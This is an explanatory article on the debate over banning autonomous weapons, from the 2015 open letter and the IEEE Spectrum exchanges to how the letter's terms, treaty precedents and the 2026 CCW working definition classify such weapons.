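# The IEEE Spectrum debate over banning killer robots after the 2015 open letter

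## What started the argument in IEEE Spectrum?

In the summer of 2015 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, ran three articles in about a week on whether states should ban autonomous weapons. They were prompted by an open letter calling for a ban, which AI and robotics researchers released on 28 July at a conference in Buenos Aires. Evan Ackerman, the magazine's robotics editor, wrote against the letter. Three of the people behind it, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh, answered him, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin then wrote that a ban was premature. The subject was not new to the magazine or the United Nations, and Ackerman and Arkin had both made their case in print before the letter was written.

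### The weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense used much the same wording in 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*. A remotely piloted drone doesn't qualify, because a person picks the target. Some weapons meet the definition only in certain modes. In a radio interview carried by GBH (2015), Russell described sentry robots in the Korean Demilitarized Zone that can spot and track a person two miles away. A switch controls whether a human has to approve the shot or the robot fires by itself.

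None of this requires a machine with a mind. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 article for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell compares a weapon's autonomy to that of a chess program. People write the program but do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up after launch, information the person who launched it did not have.

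International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, includes the Geneva Conventions. It permits killing in war but limits who may be killed and how. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants, so weapons that are indiscriminate by nature are unlawful. Fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked either. Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Where no written rule applies, the Martens Clause still limits how people may be treated, based on basic humanity and the public's sense of right and wrong.

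The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, is the UN treaty states use to restrict particular kinds of weapon. One of its protocols bans blinding lasers. States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, and diplomats and military experts from more than 90 countries came to the second meeting in Geneva in April 2015, according to Human Rights Watch (2015). The members decide by consensus, so one government can hold up all the others. In the summer of 2015 they had not yet agreed even to keep talking, and were due to decide that in November.

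### Ackerman's first article, in 2012

Ackerman opposed a ban well before the 2015 open letter. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, the international advocacy organisation, published a report warning against autonomous weapons and urging a preemptive ban, one agreed before the weapons are in wide use. About a week later Ackerman argued in *Spectrum*, in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, that urging a ban was a mistake.

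Ackerman disliked the phrase "killer robots", which he thought was meant to scare people who do not know how robots work. He wrote that robots have no motives, only programming written by humans. When campaigners worried about machines deciding when, where and whom to attack, he answered that the machines would only be following instructions, and that any danger lay with whoever gave them. This leaves out the decisions a machine has to make while following an instruction. Just as a chess program told to win must still choose each move, a weapon told to attack armed men must still determine whether the person in a doorway is one.

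Ackerman took his main example from an opponent, Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Sharkey had said in a Human Rights Watch video that a machine could not tell a little girl pointing an ice cream at it from someone pointing a rifle. Ackerman thought robots would soon do this better than people. A robot can combine high-resolution cameras, infrared and ultraviolet imaging, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and data from other robots. It could use these to work out a person's height and weight and whether the object in their hand is metal, even in the dark, in smoke, or just after the robot beside it was badly damaged. If it still could not tell, Ackerman wrote, its programmers could simply have it do nothing.

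Holding fire when in doubt protects the girl only if the robot recognizes that it is uncertain. If it confidently mistakes her ice cream cone for a gun, it will shoot. When Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell a few months later, it gave the harder example of children playing with toy guns, which can be shaped like real ones. Still, the answer rests on the serious idea that a robot doesn't have to shoot to save itself, so it can wait when a frightened soldier might shoot. Arkin later built on this point.

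Ackerman also took comfort from a Pentagon directive issued that month, which he read as a promise that military robots would "never, ever, ever" operate without a human in the loop. The passage he quoted is much weaker. It requires senior officials to certify that a design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define what level is appropriate.

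He concluded that he and Human Rights Watch disagreed because he was optimistic about robotics and the group was pessimistic. He granted that there would be accidents, but said the question was whether armed robots would, overall, do more good or more harm to people in conflict. He also thought a ban was impractical because robots were already a major part of the military.

### The 2015 letter

Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He entered the debate in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support a new campaign against killer robots. He first suggested a milder measure than a treaty, a code of conduct telling computer scientists not to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans. By April 2015 he was addressing the CCW meeting in Geneva as an AI expert. Human Rights Watch reported that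 he told delegates AI researchers were beginning to see the prospect of autonomous weapons as damaging to their reputation, and that several professional associations were moving towards votes on the matter. He recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that the talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. He and his allies concluded that PowerPoint presentations would not be enough.

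The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded and that works on large-scale risks from technology. Walsh (2015) says in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* that he "helped publish" the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". One example is armed quadcopters that can search for and eliminate people who meet certain pre-defined criteria. The signatories exclude cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make all the targeting decisions for them. They thought that deploying autonomous weapons would be practical, though not necessarily legal, within years rather than decades.

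The signatories argued for a ban because they thought a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no costly or scarce raw materials, so the signatories argued that every significant military power could mass-produce them and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They expected weapons this cheap and common to reach the black market eventually, where buyers would include terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They considered the weapons ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing a chosen ethnic group.

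The Future of Life Institute's letter mentions casualties only briefly. The signatories note that replacing soldiers with machines spares the owner's troops but lowers the threshold for going to battle. They never claim that robots would be worse than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, so a reader could accept everything Ackerman had written about the ice cream and still sign.

The signatories also wanted to protect AI's reputation. They compared most AI researchers, who do not want to build AI weapons, to the many chemists and biologists who want nothing to do with chemical or biological ones. They did not want others to tarnish the field by building AI weapons and setting off a public backlash that would deprive society of the technology's benefits. They pointed out that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, and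 that most physicists had supported the treaties banning space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

The letter ends with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories defined neither "meaningful human control" nor "offensive", and the scope of the proposed ban became a separate dispute.

The letter's formal date is 28 July 2015, which appears on its own page and in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations pressing for a treaty. Other sources differ by a day or so on the timing of events. Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015) quoted the letter on 27 July, and WBUR (2015) reported on 28 July that the researchers had shared it "yesterday". In *Open letter on AI weapons*, a post dated 29 July, Tegmark (2015) wrote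 that Russell and Walsh's press conference was "today".

The signature counts differ far more, mainly because people went on signing for years.

| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | over 1,000 | nearly 1,000 | Elektor |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| 14 August 2015 | more than 2,700 | not given | Walsh |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | more than 17,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
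| 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |

The total on the Future of Life Institute page has since reached 34,378. In the letter's first week, Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* credited it to nearly 14,000 "prominent thinkers and leading robotics researchers", but most of them did not work in AI or robotics. In the 2022 figures, about one signatory in seven is a researcher.

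That seventh of the signatories included influential people, though. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed along with 21 of his staff. At least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations also signed, including from the IEEE's own Robotics and Automation Society. Because people who built robots were now calling for a ban, Ackerman could no longer attribute the call to outsiders who misunderstood robots, as he could in 2012.

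### A week of articles

Ackerman (2015) replied quickly in *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*. He argued that nobody can stop armed robots from existing, and that the real task is to make them ethical, since they might then cause fewer casualties than armed humans do. *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography from the Washington think tank CNAS, dates the article to 29 July. That fits the article's opening lines, where Ackerman writes that the researchers presented their letter "yesterday".

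Russell, Tegmark and Walsh defended the letter's demand in a reply in the same magazine, titled "Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons". Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Walsh is a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. Their reply must have appeared between 29 July and 5 August, because Arkin's article links to it in the first paragraph, and Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015) dates that article to 5 August.

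Arkin directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech and had been in the debate for almost ten years. In his guest article for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he said he was not against a ban but thought it premature while research might still show that robots can spare civilians better than soldiers do. He thought campaigners would do better to ask for a moratorium.

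Despite the link, Arkin's piece was not really a reply to the one before it. Parts of it come from a paper he had published in July 2013, two years before the letter. Like Ackerman, Arkin had developed his position in opposition to Human Rights Watch, which feared that machines would kill civilians by mistake. The letter instead raised the concern that cheap weapons would spread to everyone, including those who would kill civilians on purpose. Russell later wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that the emphasis on targeting accuracy had been misguided "on both sides of the debate". So the two camps in *Spectrum* were partly addressing different questions, and winning the argument about accuracy would not have settled the one about proliferation.

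The argument soon spread beyond the magazine. Within days of the letter, the philosopher Jai Galliott urged people to welcome offensive autonomous weapons, and Walsh answered him on 14 August. In October, Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". In *Wallace defends AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) announced that he, Russell and Walsh had written a response to Wallace too, and thanked him for arguing publicly.

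## What would the proposed ban have covered?

The 2015 letter asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Read literally, this would cover only weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, are offensive, and are beyond meaningful human control. The letter did not define "offensive" or "beyond meaningful human control". These qualifiers matter because some weapons in service in 2015 already met the definition of autonomous, and almost nobody wanted to ban them.

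### Offensive or defensive

The usual example is the Phalanx, a large gun on warships that shoots down incoming missiles. Hall (2015), in *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger*, compares it to a household alarm. A sailor switches it on, and it then destroys whatever comes at the ship, because people are often too slow to react. Experts who spoke to Hall called it semi-autonomous because of that switch. But the usual definition of an autonomous weapon applies from the moment of activation, so switching the gun on does not count as choosing its targets, and the Phalanx is autonomous in the letter's sense.

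The philosopher Jai Galliott, a former supporter of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, used guns of this kind as evidence that the weapons described in the letter already existed. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, Galliott (2015) pointed out that the Australian navy had used such guns for years without anyone objecting. He thought nobody objected because they fire at objects rushing towards the ship far out at sea, where the risk of killing a civilian is close to nil. He concluded that states should rely on existing laws, which confine such weapons to narrow circumstances.

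Walsh replied in The Conversation that this "completely misses the point". The Phalanx is defensive, the letter asked only for a ban on offensive weapons, and he did not object to defensive ones. He added that it did not matter whether the weapons already existed, since anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers had existed before treaties banned them.

So the Phalanx falls outside the ban. But Walsh got into difficulty with another example, the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. Galliott had also claimed that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because programmers and engineers built it and a commander decided to use it. Walsh called this false and cited the SGR-A1. In automatic mode, he wrote, it will identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they unambiguously raise their hands in surrender.

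Galliott and Walsh meant different things by "intervention." Galliott counted everything people had done up to the moment of launch, so by his definition nothing people build could be autonomous, not even a landmine. Walsh counted only what people do after they switch the weapon on, which is the definition a treaty would need. But the SGR-A1, his example of a machine that can already kill by itself, guards a border. If the Phalanx is defensive because it shoots only at what approaches the ship, a sentry that shoots only at people who approach the border looks defensive too. The ban Walsh was defending would therefore probably have allowed the SGR-A1.

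"Offensive" is therefore a poor guide to what makes a weapon dangerous. People tolerate the Phalanx because of what it shoots at and where. David Akerson of the University of Denver made a similar point to Hall, saying that defence systems fire only at rockets that are already evidently hostile, whereas a fully autonomous weapon has to search for a human target. Even a purely defensive machine can kill bystanders if it works in the wrong place. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* describes an imaginary swarm of drones built only to destroy other drones. The swarm finds its targets in a crowd of civilians, dives in and explodes without human approval, because no human could approve a thousand attacks in a few moments.

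### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" was about two years old when the letter appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* credits it to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit. The phrase had caught on at the United Nations but had no settled meaning. Heather Roff, a political scientist working with Article 36, told Popular Science that everyone liked the way it sounded, but "what does it mean?" She was building a database of partly automated weapons to find out. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute approved $104,000 for a year of her research. Four weeks later it published the open letter, whose central demand depended on what the phrase meant.

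A campaign can reasonably leave definitions to negotiators, but without them it is unclear whether the ban would cover weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area and dives into the first radar transmitter it detects. (Popular Science prints the name as "Harab".) The Harpy is autonomous because it picks its own target, and offensive because it goes looking for one. Whether it is beyond meaningful human control depends on how much the person launching it has to decide. That person chooses the area and the kind of target, but does not know which radar the drone will hit or who will be standing nearby.

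The ban would have covered the Harpy if meaningful human control requires a person to approve each target, but not if choosing the area and the kind of target is enough. The signatories seem to lean towards the stricter reading, since they exempted cruise missiles on the grounds that humans make all the targeting decisions. But on that reading, every autonomous weapon is beyond meaningful human control by definition, so the phrase "beyond meaningful human control" doesn't narrow the ban. On the looser reading it does, but nobody had said which autonomous weapons it would exclude.

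The letter's own example was a quadcopter that hunts people, so the signatories plainly meant to ban it, but the loose reading might still allow it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack that was probably the first in which fully autonomous drones killed people. Ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. A person picked that field, as a person picks the area for a Harpy. The obvious difference is the target, which is radars for the Harpy and was soldiers for the swarm, but neither of the letter's qualifiers refers to the type of target.

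Ackerman's article did not deal with any of this. George Dvorsky, who had signed the letter, complained in io9, on Gizmodo, that Ackerman had ignored the words "beyond meaningful human control" and considered only robots that stay within their ethical programming, with humans still in the loop for practical purposes. The complaint is fair, but Dvorsky then explained the phrase by describing future systems of greater-than-human intelligence that fight each other too fast for people to follow. If that reading were right, the ban would miss the letter's main example, armed quadcopters, which need neither such intelligence nor such speed. Walsh thought the technology for swarms of them was practically on hardware store shelves, and that even "stupid AI" in such weapons would be very bad.

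### Could anyone draw the line?

Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, had argued since 2013 that it would be hard to specify when a weapon is autonomous "rather than merely highly automated", as they put it in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Their concern was that a definition, even if lawyers could write one, would be hard to apply to the way people and machines actually work together. If a screen shows an operator a target and gives her two seconds to object, a human is making the decision on paper, but in practice she will let through almost anything the computer proposes. Flipping a switch is enough to move a weapon like the SGR-A1 from one category to the other.

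Anderson and Waxman made this argument against a proposed moratorium as well as a ban, so it also applies to Arkin's alternative. They preferred national regulation and shared good practice, based on the existing law of armed conflict.

The British defence secretary Michael Fallon went further in 2016, when AI researchers asked his government to consider a ban. He answered, "It is too soon to ban something we simply cannot define." He also said that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, if at all. These claims seem to be in tension, because he would need some idea of what such systems are to be confident that none existed.

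Russell told a House of Lords committee in June 2023 that Britain's definition of autonomous weapons was far more demanding than those of other states, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Britain reserved "autonomous" for machines able to understand "higher-level intent" and called anything that follows identifiable rules merely automated. Under the American and UN definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it can find, select and engage targets without human intervention. Britain could therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons while giving up nothing "except for weapons that may never exist". Russell said that anyone who starts from such a definition has "defined the empty set" and has nothing left to ban.

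Russell was a campaigner, and he presented this explanation as the only way he could make sense of British policy, not as something officials had admitted. It accounts for both halves of Fallon's reply but doesn't answer Anderson and Waxman's objection, since they had never said that a definition was impossible.

### Where the line is in 2026

The US Department of Defense updated its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023, setting rules for autonomous weapons without outlawing them as a class. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the directive's requirements aim to reduce failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that could lead to unintended attacks. Sari (2026), an international lawyer, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a second computer checking the first one's targets would not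 count as one. In the CCW talks in May 2023, the United States and six allies proposed articles that spelled out what humanitarian law already requires. In their view, a weapon is unlawful if it cannot be used within that law, whether or not it is autonomous.

The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called in August for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target human beings. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says the ban on targeting people would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk of unlawful attack. It also warns that police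 or criminals could use such weapons if they are developed.

The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while it is being used for a military purpose, such as carrying troops. By the time an autonomous weapon strikes, the bus may be carrying civilians again, whereas a tank remains a military object.

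There is a good case that this line is better than the letter's, because it depends on what the weapon is built or used to attack, not on whether its owner calls it defensive. It would still allow machines to kill people, such as the crew of a tank. The July 2026 draft of the CCW expert group's report already prohibited systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, but it contained no ban on targeting people and no longer included the restriction to military objects. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, still urged states to revisit the ban on anti-personnel systems.

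The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, gives the working definition in paragraph 25. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Britain warmly welcomed the report, though it had once said that such a system could not be defined.

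According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair understood the paragraph to define systems by what they can do, not by the purpose for which they were designed. On this reading, a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class is not excluded just because humans specified the class. The chair treated the case differently when the people planning the attack had themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

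The letter, the ICRC's proposal and the working definition classify the same weapons differently. The last column shows which weapons count as lethal autonomous systems, not which would be banned.

| Weapon | 2015 letter | ICRC proposal | 2026 working definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Allowed, as defensive | Allowed against missiles | Arguably included, if it could hit a crewed aircraft |
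| SGR-A1 in automatic mode | Probably allowed, as defensive | Banned | Included |
| Harpy | Unclear | Allowed against military radars | Included, if it can kill a radar's crew |
| Quadcopter that hunts people | Banned, by the signatories' intent | Banned | Included |

Sari points out that the new definition is very broad, which is not necessarily a flaw. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment a weapon can work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair said the new wording meant the same. Sari doubts this because in a military network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Under the broader wording, states might have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

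The working definition does not include the word "offensive", and "meaningful" has largely been dropped too. The chair spoke of a requirement of control and human judgment when presenting the report the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the group's last session on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Governments still disagree about how much control is enough. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told the meeting that each state should decide what form the control takes.

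## Can a ban work when the technology is cheap and civilian?

Suppose governments did agree on which weapons to ban and how much human control to require. Ackerman thought a treaty would still achieve nothing, because armed robots are too easy to build. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* and Gizmodo both quoted his 2015 article at length. His argument has four steps:

1. The technology is cheap and plentiful. Makers of chemical and biological weapons face real barriers, but almost nothing stops a person who wants to arm a robot.
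2. Companies will keep improving the technology whatever armies do, because "everybody wants delivery drones".
3. Armies want the same improvements as delivery companies: longer flights, heavier loads and less supervision. Ackerman thought small commercial quadcopters might already match military ones at a much lower price.
4. So no treaty can prevent armed robots from existing.

Ackerman's conclusion is true if it means that someone will always be able to build an armed robot. But no arms treaty has ever stopped everyone from making the weapon it bans. To show that a ban is pointless, he needed the stronger claim that it would make no useful difference to how many armed robots people build or who gets them. His first step also leaves out the fact that shops that sell quadcopters don't sell warheads.

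Ackerman added that a ban aims at the wrong thing. If the problem is people's willingness to use technology for evil, he wrote, "we'd need a much bigger petition for that". Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, disagreed. Lin told Gizmodo that some technologies cannot be separated from their use, such as nuclear weapons, because they are inherently indiscriminate. He wasn't sure that killer robots were one of these technologies.

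Lin sympathised with the ban but, like Ackerman, found it hard to imagine how it could happen. He worried more about research than parts, because armies could use any AI work, from self-driving cars to chatbots, and "it's a short hop from innocent research to weaponization". Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, raised the same doubt, questioning why AI would be exempt from military use when the internet grew out of a network the Pentagon paid for.

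The 2015 letter called for a ban on autonomous weapons, not on the research behind them, which would be impractical to ban. A treaty can forbid the finished weapon and still allow the research, just as the chemical weapons treaty allows chemistry. It is harder to know whether anyone could tell when a state had taken the short step from civilian technology to a weapon.

### A few drones or a million

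In their *Spectrum* reply, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh defended the ban as a way to prevent an arms race between states. That is a more modest aim than stopping anyone from building an armed robot, and a treaty might achieve it even if Ackerman was right about hobbyists. A capable hobbyist might convert a handful of drones, but killing thousands of people takes thousands of drones, plus explosives, testing, storage and transport. An operation of that size needs a factory, and governments can find factories, inspect them and cut off their suppliers.

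Russell later conceded much of Ackerman's point about software. Russell (2022) wrote for the World Economic Forum that once somebody adapts a commercial drone's software for killing, the code will inevitably spread around the world, and there is no practical way to stop it. He therefore wanted states to agree on measures to keep non-state groups from converting civilian drones in very large numbers, which goes beyond the ban proposed in the 2015 letter. A ban on military weapons would not by itself stop a warlord from buying ten thousand camera drones, so governments would also have to watch the civilian trade, for instance by checking who buys in bulk.

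A second argument in *Spectrum*, over a film, centred on the difference between a few drones and a great many. In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute drama, and also screened it at the CCW meeting in Geneva. In the film, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them with a small explosive charge to the head. An executive boasts that a $25 million order could wipe out half a city. Unknown attackers then get hold of the drones and murder politicians and student activists.

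Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive on autonomy, responded to the film *Slaughterbots* in *Spectrum* in December 2017. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* called the film effective propaganda but a failed argument for a ban. Scharre pointed out that militaries were already developing ways to jam, shoot down and ensnare small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. He argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from making crude robotic weapons at home, and he doubted that it would even cover the film's drones, which pick out their victims rather precisely.

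Russell replied in January 2018 with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn. They still thought autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can launch as many as he can buy. They called Scharre's view that a ban would fail "inconsistent with the historical record".

Scharre was right about homemade weapons, but the killers in the film used mass-produced ones, and a ban could plausibly restrict mass production. His point about countermeasures is a stronger objection to the film. In 2018 the Swiss government tested a three-gram charge on a model head and found that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. The test shows that one small drone can kill one person, but it leaves open whether a million of them would get past countermeasures.

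In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) noted that in the preceding weeks attackers had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but did not think non-state groups would reach the scale of mass destruction. Rebels in Myanmar and drug cartels in Mexico have since taken up armed drones, mostly flown by remote control, but by the end of 2025 none had carried out anything like the massacres in the film *Slaughterbots*. The forecast has held so far, but this is weaker evidence about what would happen if armies stocked millions of such weapons and some went missing.

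### How earlier bans have held

Russell's group appealed to history, and the 2015 letter cited several earlier treaties. They are a mixed bag.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after joining, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Still, no government today openly claims a right to such weapons. Like drone technology, the technology also has civilian uses, since a laboratory that can make weapons can also make vaccines. But germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own troops, so most armies gave up weapons they had little use for, whereas drones are very useful to them.

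Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 visit civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. Its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine. Chlorine is the closest chemical equivalent to a commercial quadcopter. Water companies buy it in bulk, so no treaty could get rid of it, and the convention instead forbids its use as a weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows what private groups can do despite the barriers Ackerman had in mind. It had trained chemists and plenty of money, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a state arsenal could have killed.

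Inspectors can check chemicals more easily than they could check drones. They can measure how much of a substance a chemical plant makes, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine running different code.

Blinding lasers are the precedent closest to a preemptive ban. A 1995 protocol to the CCW forbids states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently. Walsh cited it as a success, and no army is known to have used such a laser in battle since. The protocol is also evidence against Ackerman's 2012 complaint that a ban would ignore what military robotics contributes to civilian life, since surgeons still use lasers on eyes and soldiers still use them to measure distance. But armies had other ways to disable an enemy, so they gave up little under this ban too.

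Landmines are a tougher test because armies did want them. An anti-personnel mine is cheap and simple, and goes off without anyone choosing the victim. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people uses wording from the mine treaty. More than 160 states joined that treaty after 1997 and destroyed tens of millions of mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and insurgents kept making their own mines.

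Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which uses mines heavily in Ukraine. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for this. The five withdrawals are the best historical evidence for the sceptics, because these governments had accepted the ban for more than a decade and dropped it when they thought they might have to fight an enemy that had not accepted it.

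The record on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, is similar. More than 110 states joined the 2008 convention, and by the end of 2023 its members had destroyed their declared stocks. Russia and Ukraine never joined, and both have fired cluster munitions in the current war. The United States supplied some of Ukraine's. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025. Stigma still had some effect in the United States, which is also outside the treaty and kept a stockpile. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, stopped in 2016, partly because political opposition had made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

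A 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that landmines and cluster munitions are a poor model for autonomous weapons. Armies had used both for decades, and everyone could see the harm to civilians, so the treaties were worth having even without the major powers. By contrast, only the most advanced militaries were likely to use autonomous weapons for some time, and a treaty without those militaries would be worth comparatively little. This conflicts with Ackerman's argument that a ban would fail because anyone could build the weapons. The war in Ukraine fits Ackerman's view better on this point.

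The precedents show that a ban on dual-use technology can work, at least partly. They also suggest that bans hold best when armies don't much want the weapon, and armies seem to want autonomous drones, as they did landmines, more than they wanted blinding lasers. A reply to Russell in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that if effective autonomous weapons spread widely, rivals will use them and norms against them will probably lose their force.

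### Wallace and the arms race

A ban can be futile without being harmful. Vice's writer, who sided with Ackerman, noted that futility "isn't really an argument against a ban". Sam Wallace, the former US army officer, called the proposal dangerous as well as unrealistic. His objection came from game theory. Two rival states must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. A state that holds back is at its rival's mercy if the rival builds them, and a state that builds them gains an advantage if the rival holds back. Each state therefore does better by building them whatever its rival does, so a ban would restrain only the states honest enough to keep it.

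Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered Wallace on the website KurzweilAI, in a text separate from their similarly titled *Spectrum* reply. They argued that Wallace had described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and that such dilemmas are a reason to have treaties. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* made the same case more plainly, arguing that an arms race sacrifices everyone's long-term interest for a short-term gain.

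A treaty works by changing the payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state gains G by cheating, other states catch it with probability p, and it loses L if caught. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever G is greater than p × L. Inspections raise p, while sanctions, or the prospect that rivals will start building too, raise L.

For autonomous weapons p could be very low, since a state might keep a legal fleet of remotely piloted drones and load the forbidden software on the first day of a war. This is the best version of Wallace's objection, and the chemical weapons precedent doesn't answer it. A partial answer is that if switching to autonomy is that easy, the victim can do it too, so the cheat's lead may be short and G small. But then every army would keep the software ready, and the treaty would be a promise not to use it first, which is worth something but much less than the letter's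 signatories hoped for.

The ban's defenders also challenged their critics to say where an arms race would end. The Future of Life Institute (2015) had said the "obvious" endpoint was cheap weapons in everybody's hands. Critics have offered at least two other endings, which are that defences keep up, as Scharre expected in 2017, or that deterrence works. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), which broadly warns about these weapons, concedes that building fully autonomous ones to deter an enemy may become a practical necessity, as with nuclear arms. The comparison offers little reassurance, because nuclear deterrence relies on a small number of owners who would know whom to hit back, while cheap drones could have hundreds of owners and the victim may not know who sent them.

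In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre said that competition between armies will push them to let machines decide alone in some kinds of fighting. He quoted a former deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, who wondered how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide badly but faster. Stock exchanges have had flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another too quickly for people to step in. Scharre fears a similar "flash war", which nobody could halt the way an exchange halts trading. He likes the idea of a speed limit but doesn't know how to enforce one. He agrees with much of the letter's account of the danger but doubts that a ban would work.

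### The record by late 2026

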